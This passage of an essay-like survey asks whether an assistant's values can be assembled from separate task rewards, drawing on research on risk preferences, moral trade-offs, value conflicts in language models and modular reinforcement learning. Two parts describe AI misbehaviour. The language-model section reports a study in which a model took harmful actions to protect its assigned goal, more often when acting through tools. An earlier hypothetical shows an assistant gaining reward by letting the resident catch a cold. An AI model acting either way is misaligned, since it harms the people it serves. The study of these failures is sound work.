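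The options within each choice differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept. Einav and colleagues ranked the options by risk and checked whether employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one choice also did so in the others.

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental | 0.24 |
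| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Health and retirement savings | 0.06 |

The average over all 15 pairs was 0.19. It was between 0.16 and 0.26 with other statistical methods and with controls for how likely each employee was to make a claim. So the choices share a common component, but it is much stronger between similar choices.

These correlations look low, but they would be below 1 even if nobody's attitude to risk ever changed. For example, 100 employees with constant attitudes might face two choices about insurance. In one, insurance is so cheap that only the boldest person goes without it. In the other, it is so expensive that only the most cautious person buys it. The correlation between the two choices would be only 0.01.

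As a more realistic benchmark, Einav and colleagues compared the same people's health insurance choices in 2003, under the old set of options, and in 2004, under the new one. The correlation was 0.20, about the same as the average between different kinds of choice in 2004. They also found that an employee's other five choices explained 23% of the variation in health insurance choices, while age, sex, pay and other personal details explained 4%. For retirement savings, the insurance choices explained only 0.4%, and personal details again explained 4%.

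Full consistency is a stricter standard. To test it, Einav and colleagues asked how many employees could have made all six choices with a single level of risk aversion. In their model, the value of an insurance option in domain $d$ is

$$E\big[u(w - \lambda_d\,x - p)\big],$$

where $w$ is the employee's wealth, $p$ is the premium, $x$ is the uncertain cost that the insurance leaves the employee to pay, and $u$ is the employee's utility from money. The number $\lambda_d$ lets people exaggerate or underestimate the risks in that domain, but it has to be the same for everyone. Just over 30% of employees made choices that fit.

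The test allows the whole workforce to be more cautious about teeth than about pensions, because $\lambda_d$ accounts for that difference. But it also assumes that similar employees expect similar costs, so someone who bought generous health insurance because she expected an operation could look inconsistent. Some of the failures may also be due to employees' mistakes. The correlation between health insurance and retirement savings was higher among employees who had adjusted their investments during the year (0.08, compared with 0.05 for the others), though still very weak.

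Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, compared how risk-averse each household was when choosing deductibles for home and car insurance. A deductible is the amount a household pays towards a claim before the insurer pays anything. This comparison is more demanding than checking whether a household ranked similarly among other households in each choice.

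Suppose a household makes a home insurance claim every 20 years on average, and pays \$35 a year to lower its deductible from \$500 to \$250. The lower deductible saves an average of \$12.50 a year, so the household is paying extra for security. It makes a car insurance claim every 10 years on average, so the same reduction there would save \$25 a year, but the household refuses to pay \$35 for it. No single attitude to risk explains both choices, because the household accepted the reduction that saves less and refused the one that saves more at the same price.

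Barseghyan and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that risk preferences are stable. Many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars, and the result held up under several other modelling assumptions. But the main analysis assumes that households judge their chances of a claim correctly. If they overestimate the chance of a burst pipe, the difference between home and car might come from their beliefs rather than their priorities.

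The size of the stakes may explain some of the variation. In a later study of three property deductibles and two limits on liability cover, Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) found that households' ranking by willingness to take risks stayed roughly the same between choices with similar stakes, but not between choices with very different stakes.

In all of these choices, people trade money against money, so the choices don't show how much cleaning someone would give up for an hour of company, or whether that amount changes with the situation. But if even attitudes to financial risk carry over so unevenly, a library's makers can't assume that priorities learned in one part of life apply in another.

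### Standards that depend on a role

One explanation is that people work out their preferences when they have to choose, instead of consulting a fixed ranking. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe three stages in this process. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant value, such as health or honesty, then tries to weigh those evaluations against each other in a way that depends on the context, and finally decides.

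People cannot always weigh one value against another, and when they can't, there is no exchange rate for a machine to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would make her prefer it, but it might not.

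They conclude that learning rewards is suitable only for narrow tasks and for contexts where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. An AI system with a limited job should instead meet the standards for that job, and a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate these standards.

This also changes how to interpret the data. Someone who rates an AI system's answers may be judging whether each is a good answer of its kind rather than reporting what she wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* raises another problem with such ratings.

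Developers collect the ratings once. As that 2026 paper points out, the trained model then continues to reflect those ratings as its users and the world change.

Roles would settle some of the household assistant's choices without any points. If a woman has fallen, any competent carer helps her before arranging the cushions. But the assistant is also a cook and a cleaner. If the resident asks for a cake that her doctor has forbidden, a good cook might bake it and a good carer might refuse. The instruction "be a good assistant" gives the right answer only if someone has already worked out how a good assistant ranks her health against her freedom to choose.

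*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes asking many people about their values to build a "moral graph", which would record some of these rankings. Each entry has a context and two cards describing values, and the second card is the wiser one for that context. For example, when the resident is crying, "stay with someone in distress" might be wiser than "keep the house in order".

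This records the context from the start and relies on what people say about their values instead of guessing from their behaviour. But the entries give an order and no amounts. The assistant could learn from them to comfort her before mopping, but not how long to stay while the water spreads. Each entry also applies to only one context, so a new situation needs either new entries or a way to decide which old context it resembles.

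### Letting the weights depend on the context

The formal reply to all these objections is to keep the task rewards and let their weights vary:

$$r = \sum_i w_i(c)\, r_i.$$

Here $c$ is the context and $w_i(c)$ is the weight of task $i$ in that context. The resident's sister can then change how much a clean kitchen matters without changing what counts as clean, because the functions $w_i(c)$ contain all the priorities.

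The claim that the weights on different values depend on the context has content only if a few features of the context determine the weights by a simple rule. If the weights can depend on the context in any way at all, the claim is empty, like any unrestricted rule for combining values.

The makers can test whether each circumstance always multiplies the rate by the same factor. Suppose a point of care is normally worth 2 points of cleaning, but 6 when the resident is ill and 1 when her sister is coming. Illness triples the rate and the visit halves it, so if the rule holds, a point of care should be worth 3 points of cleaning when she is ill and her sister is coming. The makers can ask her whether it is. With ten yes-or-no features, such a rule needs only 11 numbers instead of 1,024, because it uses the normal rate and one factor for each feature.

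The Alcoa model is a simple version of this idea, with one adjustment per domain that is the same for everyone. About 70% of employees didn't fit it. Unless most of those employees were making mistakes or had unusual expectations, a library would also need adjustments for each person.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values may offer another way to describe changes in priorities with fewer numbers. It arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides. If a situation that made security more important also raised its neighbours and lowered the values opposite, we could describe the change by its direction on the circle and its strength. Without such a pattern, we would need nine exchange rates for the ten values in every context. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through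 Value Conflicts* (2026) uses the circle to derive 12 pairs of opposed values for testing language models, though such tests provide evidence about the priorities of models, not those of people.

A program could also infer the context instead of having engineers define it. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained a program on unlabelled demonstrations of related tasks. The program learns a reward $f(s,a,m)$ that depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and a hidden variable $m$, which might represent the goal's position in a maze. It also learns to estimate $m$ from a demonstration. Since the learned reward could otherwise end up not depending on $m$, the training favours rewards that produce behaviour from which $m$ can be recovered. After training, the program can infer the reward for a new task with a similar structure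 from one demonstration.

With this method, an assistant that watched the resident for one evening might recognise from her choices that company came first, but only after she had made them. To know her priorities in advance, it would have to predict $m$ from things it can already observe, such as the time of day or the sister's train ticket on the table. That requires the same link between circumstances and priorities as $w_i(c)$.

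Even a perfect record of her choices in every context would not determine how large the weights in one context are relative to those in another. When she is ill, a point of care is worth 6 points of cleaning, but the weights for care and cleaning could be 6 and 1 or 2 and one third, because both pairs lead to the same choices while she is ill. If the normal weights are 2 and 1, however, the pair 6 and 1 triples the reward for every bit of care, so an assistant that maximises its total reward over the year could do better by letting her catch a cold. To rule this out, the makers need evidence of how she compares being ill with being well, such as how much trouble she takes to avoid illness.

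## Are there values that show only when tasks conflict?

Suppose the assistant's makers film the resident for a year but keep only the hours when nothing competes with what she is doing. They could learn from these recordings what she counts as a clean floor or a good phone call, but not whether she would leave the floor dirty to take the call.

### What recordings without conflict leave open

Suppose each value has a reward $r_i$ and a positive weight $w_i$, and only one reward varies between the actions available in each demonstration. The resident picks the action with the highest $w_i r_i$, which is also the action with the highest $r_i$, whatever the weight is. Every list of positive weights therefore fits every demonstration of this kind, no matter how many are recorded.

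A conflict does rule some out. One evening the resident leaves the washing-up, worth 3 points of cleaning reward, to take a call from her sister, worth 2 points of company reward. If $w_1$ is the weight of company and $w_2$ the weight of cleaning, her choice implies $2w_1 \ge 3w_2$. In general, choosing $x$ points of one value over $y$ points of another implies

$$w_1 x \ge w_2 y.$$

A point of company is therefore worth at least 1.5 points of cleaning. On another evening, she cuts short a call worth 1 point to mop up a spill worth 4, so a point of company is worth at most 4 points of cleaning. Before these two evenings, the ratio could have been any positive number.

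As with ten tasks, nine exchange rates that link all ten values are enough if the weights are constant and the rewards add up, but the makers' choice of which nine affects how large the errors can get. Suppose they know each rate only to within a factor of 1.5. If they compare the first value with the second, the second with the third and so on, the rate between the first and the tenth could be wrong by a factor of $1.5^9 \approx 38$. If they instead compare one value, such as company, with each of the other nine, any two values are at most two steps apart, and the worst error is a factor of $1.5^2 = 2.25$.

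Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, separate questions about one feature from questions about whole outcomes. Suppose the resident is indifferent between soup and a gamble with a 70% chance of her favourite dinner and a 30% chance of her least favourite. Soup then scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst dinner to 1 for the best. She can work this out without thinking about floors or phone calls. But to convert dinner scores into overall utility, she has to judge whole days, such as one on which dinner is perfect and everything else goes as badly as possible. With ten values, there are ten such days. The method uses as few questions about whole days as it can, because people struggle to consider more than five or six features at once.

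If the rewards don't simply add up, nine rates aren't enough. The resident might give up either a tidy kitchen or an early night for a call from her sister, but refuse to give up both, because a dirty kitchen is much worse when she is tired. Choices between two of these values wouldn't show this. Ten values form 120 groups of three, and any of those groups could interact in a similar way.

One objection is that recordings without conflict hardly exist. Schwartz (2022) holds that almost any behaviour has implications for more than one value, and that trade-offs between competing values guide what people do. Someone washing up, for example, could be resting instead. But to use this as evidence, the makers would need to know what else she could have done and how much she would have enjoyed it, which a film of the washing-up doesn't show. Asking her in advance may not help much either. According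 to Schwartz, people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action would serve one value at the expense of another.

### Fairness and promises

In Schwartz's account, people already have an order of priorities, and conflict reveals it. Some other values apply only when someone has at least two claims on their time.

Suppose the assistant has ten hours to divide between the resident and her husband, and each hour of help is worth 1 point to whoever receives it. The total is 10 points whether each gets five hours or she gets all ten. If her points are weighted even slightly more than his, the weighted sum is highest when she gets all ten hours. No pair of weights makes the equal split score higher than every other split.

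If help had diminishing returns, sharing the hours would score higher. For example, if $t$ hours of help are worth $\sqrt t$ points, the equal split scores about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. But the equal split scores higher because the first few hours do the most good, and it would still do so even if the husband had received all the help last week.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness often depends on the history of decisions, and people often need to assess it along the way as well as at the end. If the husband gets all the help from January to June and the resident gets all of it from July to December, their totals for the year are equal, but the resident has good reason to complain in June.

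An assistant could remember every hour it ever gave each person, but *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) shows that remembering everything can make the problem too hard to compute. It proposes giving less weight to older allocations. For example, the assistant might keep a running total for each person and shrink both totals by a tenth every week. If the current state included these totals, an ordinary reward function could account for fairness. That function would still have to depend on both people's totals, so recordings of the assistant's work for only one of them would not be enough to learn it.

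Promises depend on the past in another way. *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) describes several prima facie duties, each of which would settle what to do if no other moral consideration applied. They include keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, and not injuring them. Some rest on relationships, such as those between creditor and debtor or between friends, rather than on how much good an act would produce.

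In Ross's main example, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He thinks one extra unit doesn't justify breaking the promise, and that only a much larger difference would.

A demonstration without conflict can't reveal this duty. If a carer promises to read to the resident at four o'clock and does so, perhaps reading was the best use of the hour. The promise makes a visible difference only if the carer has something slightly better to do and reads to her anyway. In Ross's numbers, that choice would show that keeping the promise counts for more than 1 unit. If the carer would break it to help the victims of an accident, its weight also has an upper limit.

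A promise still matters after someone has rightly broken it. Ross says that we feel compunction and recognise a duty to make it up to the person we let down. Suppose an assistant breaks a promise to read to someone because it has to help accident victims. If it only compares total rewards, it will help the victims and then move on to its next task, such as the laundry. To make amends, it also needs a reward for apologising and finding another time to read, which it has reason to do only because one task displaced another.

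A defender of the library could add a penalty for broken promises to the reward that all tasks share. This is a good answer in simple cases, as long as the assistant keeps a record of its promises. It would not satisfy Ross, who rejects any fixed rule for weighing duties against each other. He compares reaching the overall verdict to judging how beautiful a poem is from its particular beauties and defects. But he points out that his opponents, who aim only to produce the most good, must also decide without a rule whether some piece of knowledge is better than some pleasure.

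### Comparisons that cause offence

The easiest way to learn people's exchange rates between values is to ask them, but some object to the question. Fiske and Tetlock note in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it confusing and morally offensive to be asked the monetary worth of their children or their acts of friendship.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) measured this reaction. In one experiment, students from campus political groups judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine that American law forbade or restricted, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights for orphans. On a 7-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden or restricted ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the latter, but the libertarians, only 12 of the students, hardly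 minded. What counts as taboo therefore depends on the community, and makers who learned the taboos in one household could get them wrong in another.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version he could spend \$1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other hospital needs. Tetlock and colleagues call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other version he had one liver and two dying boys, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred values. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. The average outrage was:

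| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, not the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chooses between two boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Johnny gets his transplant in both cases in the first row, but readers were much angrier when Robert had thought about the decision for a long time. A reward that depends only on who lives and where the money goes can't represent this difference. Thinking for a long time had the opposite effect when Robert had to choose between two boys, presumably because it showed that he took both lives seriously.

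These were reactions to a fictional stranger, and hesitating over a child's life may simply have made him seem a worse person. They don't show that people would give up anything to protect a sacred value. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's actual choices may contradict what they say about infinite worth. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. The resident might refuse to put a price on her daughter's visits and yet ask her to come less often because the train is expensive. Her choices in real conflicts could then reveal an exchange rate between visits and money, even if being asked about it would upset her.

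### Conflicts inside language models

Language models are easier to study because researchers can put the same model through thousands of conflicts. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* compares how ten models answer a standard 40-item values questionnaire, which involves no conflicts, with what they favour when two values clash. The conflict test has 1,440 questions generated from 36 scenarios, three for each of the 12 pairs of opposed values. In one scenario, a country plans a dam that would give it power over its region but ruin its neighbours' rivers. Another model scored how far each answer acted on a value, from 1 to 6, and the study compared each value's standing relative to the others.

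| Value | Average shift in conflicts | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Achievement and security each rose in half of the models and fell in the other half. Tradition and conformity are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as are benevolence and universalism, but in each pair one value rose and the other fell. This is evidence against the idea that a single direction on the circle could describe how a situation changes someone's priorities.

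Conflict alone may not explain the shifts, since the questionnaire and the scenarios also differ in topic and format. The models' priorities were easy to change. Telling a model to argue for one side of a scenario instead of the other changed its score for the relevant value by 2.46 points on average, more than twice the largest shift in the table.

If no conflict between values helped to predict another, a library would need evidence about all of them. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested whether conflicts between some pairs of values help to predict conflicts between others. They wrote 379 requests, each setting two of ten values against each other, such as a request for a glowing review of a café the user has never visited. In most tests, the model's instructions specified which value should come first. A second model then judged how well each answer preserved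 the two values.

For each pair, Che and Wu looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and found the direction that best separated answers favouring one value from answers favouring the other. They then found the axis that these directions had most in common and gave each value $i$ a number $\lambda_i$ on it. The score for a conflict between values $i$ and $j$ is

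$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,z,$$

where $z$ is the position of the model's current activations on the axis. For example, if honesty is 0.5 above helpfulness and privacy is 0.3 above helpfulness, honesty must be 0.2 above privacy. The method can therefore score a conflict between honesty and privacy without having seen one.

Che and Wu left out one pair of values at a time and measured the AUROC, the probability that the method correctly ranks an answer that violated the stated priority against one that respected it. Guessing would give 0.5. The averages for five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. For conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy, the method did nearly as well as one trained on the pair itself. It was weaker when both values were protective, such as fairness and privacy. The shared axis seems to capture a broad contrast between doing what the user wants and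 protecting someone, which doesn't help much in those cases.

Che and Wu's first set of ten pairs was only one more than the minimum needed to link ten values. Privacy and fairness each appeared in a single pair, and the results from this set ranked honesty and fairness incorrectly relative to privacy. When Che and Wu repeated the calculation on random resamples of the requests, one model's order for honesty and privacy was wrong 88% of the time. Adding six more pairs made the order more reliable. Nine exchange rates are enough in theory, but noisy evidence requires several chains of comparisons between any two values.

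The method doesn't recover everything a library of reward functions would need. It uses activations from the whole answer, so it can identify which value the answer favoured but not predict this in advance. It also ranks answers without measuring how much of one value the model would give up for another. Still, what it finds does affect behaviour. In one model, pushing the activations along a direction built from other pairs shifted the answers the intended way for all eight pairs tested. The average shift was 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for a direction learned from the pair itself and 3.2 for a random one.

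Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, came closer to testing a library. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 252 conflicts in which it could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. Before looking at these conflicts, they put 14 goals on a scale of importance by having the model compare goals with each other, and put 18 harms on a scale of severity in the same way. They then predicted how strongly the model would favour the harmful option from

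$$D = \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H,$$

where $G$ is the importance of the goal and $H$ the severity of the harm.

This rule explained 56% of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it, compared with 23% for the goal alone and 30% for the harm alone. It still explained 54% for goals that appeared in none of the conflicts used to fit it. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the severity of the harm raised the figure only to 59%.

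The results are encouraging for a library, because two separate scales and three further numbers ($\alpha$, $\beta_G$ and $\beta_H$) account for over half of the variation in 252 conflicts. But those three numbers had to come from the conflicts themselves, because comparing goals with goals and harms with harms can't show how much harm a goal is worth. The scales also missed something about individual items, since an additive rule explained 81% of the variation when Jaipersaud and Creager instead fitted a separate number for each goal and each harm directly to the conflicts. A harm's importance relative to other harms was therefore only a rough guide to its weight against a goal.

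The model's choice also depended on how it had to respond. In 94 of the conflicts, retold as short stories, it chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in words and 74% of the time when it had to call a software tool.

None of these results settles the question for people, because training could give a model simpler priorities than any person has, or priorities that depend more on the wording of a prompt.

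### Resolving conflicts as a task of its own

A defender of the library can accept that single tasks don't reveal priorities and add a reward function for resolving conflicts between tasks. Developers would train it on recordings of such conflicts, just as they train the cooking reward on recordings of cooking.

There is some evidence that people's minds work like this. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, propose that separate mental systems handle relationships such as kinship and trade, and that another system takes over when they produce conflicting judgments. This system would weigh the competing values, work out which options are available and pick the one that feels most right.

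In one study, 1,745 people imagined a country that was about to win a war. Bombing civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Each person judged two sets of 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake. The sets were identical except that in one, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Half of the people saw that set first. Of all participants, 71% chose a compromise in at least one set, sacrificing some civilians to save some of the soldiers.

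The compromises were also consistent. If someone's choice in one version implies that outcome A is better than outcome B, no later choice should imply the reverse. In the original story, 71% of people never broke this rule, whereas simulated people answering at random broke it a median of 61 times. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who explains such judgments as a contest between emotion and reasoning, replied that his rival theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that it can't explain compromises this consistent. The consistency shows that people can balance two moral values in an orderly way, but it is weaker evidence that a separate system does the balancing.

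However, an entry for conflicts isn't a task reward in the original sense, because it takes the other entries' scores as inputs and the makers can't learn it from any single task. It may also have to grow with the library, since an eleventh value adds ten new pairs. Such rules can take up much of a written policy. Of the 26 clauses in the longest policy that Che and Wu gave their models, ten describe single values, twelve give one value priority over another, and four add conditions or override other rules.

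This gives the makers no reason to leave the entry out, because the assistant has to resolve conflicts somehow. But it matters for the claim that task rewards add up to a person's values, since the entry may contain much of what that person cares about. In the war dilemma, Guzmán and colleagues could describe the average judgments in each story with two numbers, the weight on civilians' lives and how strongly people responded to the number of soldiers saved. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when nobody had chosen the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With 6 million soldiers at risk and two saved for every civilian killed, that change raises the number of civilians spared from about 1.3 million to about 2.1 million, out of 3 million. If the rewards for sparing civilians and saving soldiers were each based on the number of lives, neither would record who had volunteered.

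## Can separate task modules act well together?

Some researchers keep the task rewards separate. They give each reward its own module, which scores every available action, and a chooser combines the scores to pick one. A simulated rabbit that had to find food and avoid a wolf worked this way, and so did the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to people crossing a virtual room. This design can make a large problem much easier to learn, but the agent can stand still forever if the modules are built on a wrong assumption about what it will do next.

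### Adding up Q-values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described a very simple design of this kind. At every step:

1. Each module calculates a Q-value for every available action, using only its own reward.
2. The chooser adds up the Q-values for each action.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each module receives its own reward and updates its Q-values.

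Suppose the assistant finds water across the hallway and the resident crying beside it.

| Action | Cleaning | Care | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the hallway | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sit with her | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Drop a towel on the water, then sit with her | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The assistant drops the towel, although neither module ranks that action first. A chooser that can only pick one module's top-ranked action, like the one built for the rabbit, could not choose this compromise.

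A Q-value includes future rewards, so it depends on what the agent does afterwards. Let $r_j$ be the reward of module $j$, and suppose that the agent follows policy $\pi$. Expected totals add up, so

$$\sum_j Q_j^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where the right-hand side is the Q-value for the total reward $r = \sum_j r_j$. This is true of any policy, as long as every module evaluates the same one.

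A learning rule called Sarsa meets that condition. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, arrives in state $s'$ and picks its next action $a'$, each module moves its estimate of $Q_j(s,a)$ towards

$$r_j + \gamma Q_j(s',a').$$

Every module uses the same $a'$, the action the agent actually takes. The modules' targets therefore add up to the target of a single Sarsa learner trained on the total reward. Russell and Zimdars found that an agent built from Sarsa modules reaches the best overall policy.

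Q-learning, another common rule, replaces the agent's real next action with the best one for the module:

$$r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a').$$

In the hallway, the cleaning module would count on mopping, for 6 points, and the care module on sitting with her, for 7. Together they value the situation at 13 points, but no single action is worth more than 10. In general,

$$\sum_j \max_{a} Q_j(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(s,a),$$

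and the two sides differ whenever no single action is best for every module. Russell and Zimdars found that Q-learning modules lead to worse behaviour overall.

The Sarsa result also limits what the design can contribute to an account of someone's values. If the chooser gives module $j$ a weight $w_j$, the weighted sum of Q-values equals the Q-value for the weighted sum of rewards, so the agent behaves like one with a single reward and fixed weights. Keeping the rewards separate delays the addition until the agent acts, but the chooser still needs the same weights to trade one reward off against another. Engineers have used summed Sarsa modules to schedule eye movements and to plan maintenance in the petroleum industry. As Simpkins and Isbell point out, one team wrote all the modules in each of these projects, so the reward scales already matched.

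### An agent that waits forever

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how badly Q-learning modules can fail. An agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2, or stay put. Reaching either goal ends the episode, so the agent can't reach both. Each goal is worth 1 and has its own module, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Each module values waiting as if the agent will go to that module's goal at the next step, which is worth 0.9 now, so waiting scores 1.8 in total. Going to either goal scores 1 for one module and 0 for the other, a total of 1, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and it never earns anything. If both modules had evaluated the agent's real options, they would have valued one step of waiting at 0.9 in total, and the agent would have gone straight to a goal.

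A household assistant might have one module for baking a cake and another for making an omelette, but only one egg left. Each module predicts that its dish will get the egg tomorrow, so the assistant leaves the egg in the fridge until it goes bad.

Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and can't choose. The agent's problem is worse than the donkey's, because waiting scores strictly more than acting, so breaking ties at random would not help. Nor do the goals have to be equally good. For goals worth $r_1 \ge r_2$, the agent waits whenever

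$$\gamma\,(r_1 + r_2) > r_1.$$

If the two goals are equally valuable, the agent waits at any discount factor above 0.5. At 0.9, it waits unless one goal is at least nine times as valuable as the other.

If the agent could reach the second goal one step after the first, going to the first would score $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, so it would not wait. But agents can get stuck even when they could eventually reach every goal. In another example from the paper, three fruits are each two steps away, one to the north, one to the east and one to the west, and there is a wall to the south. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, moving north scores $0.9 + 2(0.9)^3 \approx 2.36$, while walking into the wall scores $3(0.9)^2 = 2.43$, so the agent walks into the wall forever.

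Laroche and colleagues call such situations attractors. They prove that attractors cannot exist if every action is at least as good for every task as losing a turn. This can be true of scheduling problems, but it is rarely true of an agent that moves around a house, where going to the kitchen takes it away from the bedroom.

### Three remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to make the modules discount future rewards heavily. A discount factor of at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions, rules out attractors if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the environment is deterministic. With four moves, the limit is one third. A reward that arrives after five further steps counts for less than half a percent of its value, so a task at the other end of the house would have almost no effect on what the agent does.

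Another remedy is to have each module calculate its Q-values as if the agent's future actions will be random. All the modules then evaluate the same policy, so their Q-values add up correctly, but that policy is terrible. Laroche and colleagues note that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, because random steps on a bridge often end in a fall. A household assistant might avoid carrying hot soup for the same reason.

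The third remedy, called empathic planning, has each module evaluate the policy the chooser actually follows, much as Sarsa does. It provably leads to the best overall policy if every module has access to the whole state.

Laroche and colleagues tried all three in Pac-Boy, a game in which the player collects fruit in a maze of 76 squares while two ghosts move at random. A fruit is worth 1 point and touching a ghost costs 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning modules took the player to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, the same kind of modules played almost perfectly. Modules that assumed random actions made the player avoid ghosts too much, so it rarely collected all the fruit. Empathic modules also came close to the best possible score. When random noise was added to the rewards, they did better than the ordinary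 modules with the 0.4 factor, even with noise of 100 times the variance, because the low factor gives distant fruit little weight.

The game also shows why separate modules can be worth these complications. It has about $10^{28}$ states, far too many for a table. A module for one fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, which makes 152 situations. However, without information about the ghosts, the module can't predict when one will make the player turn back, so it has to estimate what the chooser will do next. The proof for empathic planning then no longer applies, although Laroche and colleagues never saw the method fail to converge.

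Sarsa and empathic modules are also harder to reuse in a library, because their Q-values depend on all the other modules. Each module's Q-values describe how its task fares when the whole agent is in charge. If the makers add a laundry module, the assistant will spend its mornings differently, and the old Q-values for cleaning and care will be out of date. The reward for cleaning can go into a new assistant unchanged, but the Q-values have to be learned again. Q-learning modules don't have this problem because each ignores the others, which is also why adding up their Q-values gives the wrong total. Simpkins and Isbell found that their chooser did equally well with either kind of module, since it never adds up Q-values.

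### A module for each bodily need

Animals' needs are a natural test for modules because an animal often can't be near food and water at the same time. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step, and rose when the agent stood where that resource was plentiful. The aim was to keep all four levels at 5 over 30,000 steps, although the agent could see only the nine squares around it.

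One version of the agent used a single neural network and one reward for all four needs. The other had a smaller network for each need and added up the networks' Q-values. Each version had about 1.09 million parameters in total.

The single network needed a long period of random actions at the start to do well. With almost no random exploration, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the agent's needs make it explore. When hunger is strongest, the agent goes to the food, and on the way the module for water learns about places it would never have led the agent to.

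Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The single network then failed to keep the other three levels steady and did not clearly recover. The modular agent carried on almost as before.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) extended the comparison to more environments. Modular agents again explored without extra randomness, and they coped better with changing environments and with a growing number of needs. The paper attributes the improvement to the modules exploring more and representing the problem more efficiently. It adds that this might be why people have long described themselves as having several selves. Simulations can show that such a mind would learn well, but not that people have one.

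In the 2022 experiment, some of the advantage may have come from the rewards rather than the modules. Let $d_i$ be the distance of level $i$ from its target. Each module's reward was the fall in $d_i^2$, whereas the single network's reward was the fall in $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^4}$, which depends mostly on the largest $d_i$. Suppose the agent is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, and its other needs are satisfied. Removing the water shortage gives the water module a reward of 1 but gives the single network a reward of only about 0.03.

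The modules also used Q-learning, so they could in principle have got stuck like Laroche's agent. Their discount factor was 0.5, exactly the value at which the agent with two equal goals starts to wait. Dulberg and colleagues chose it because it worked best for the single network. With a discount factor this low, the experiment provides little evidence about modules that plan far ahead.

Above all, the experiment did not require deciding how much each need should count relative to the others. Every need had the same target, starting level and reward formula, so a unit of food counted as much as a unit of water. That may be reasonable for a simulated body, but there is no similar reason to count an hour of company and a clean floor equally. Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the plain sum with a chooser that learns to reweight the needs, but that chooser would need its own reward.

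### New weights for known features

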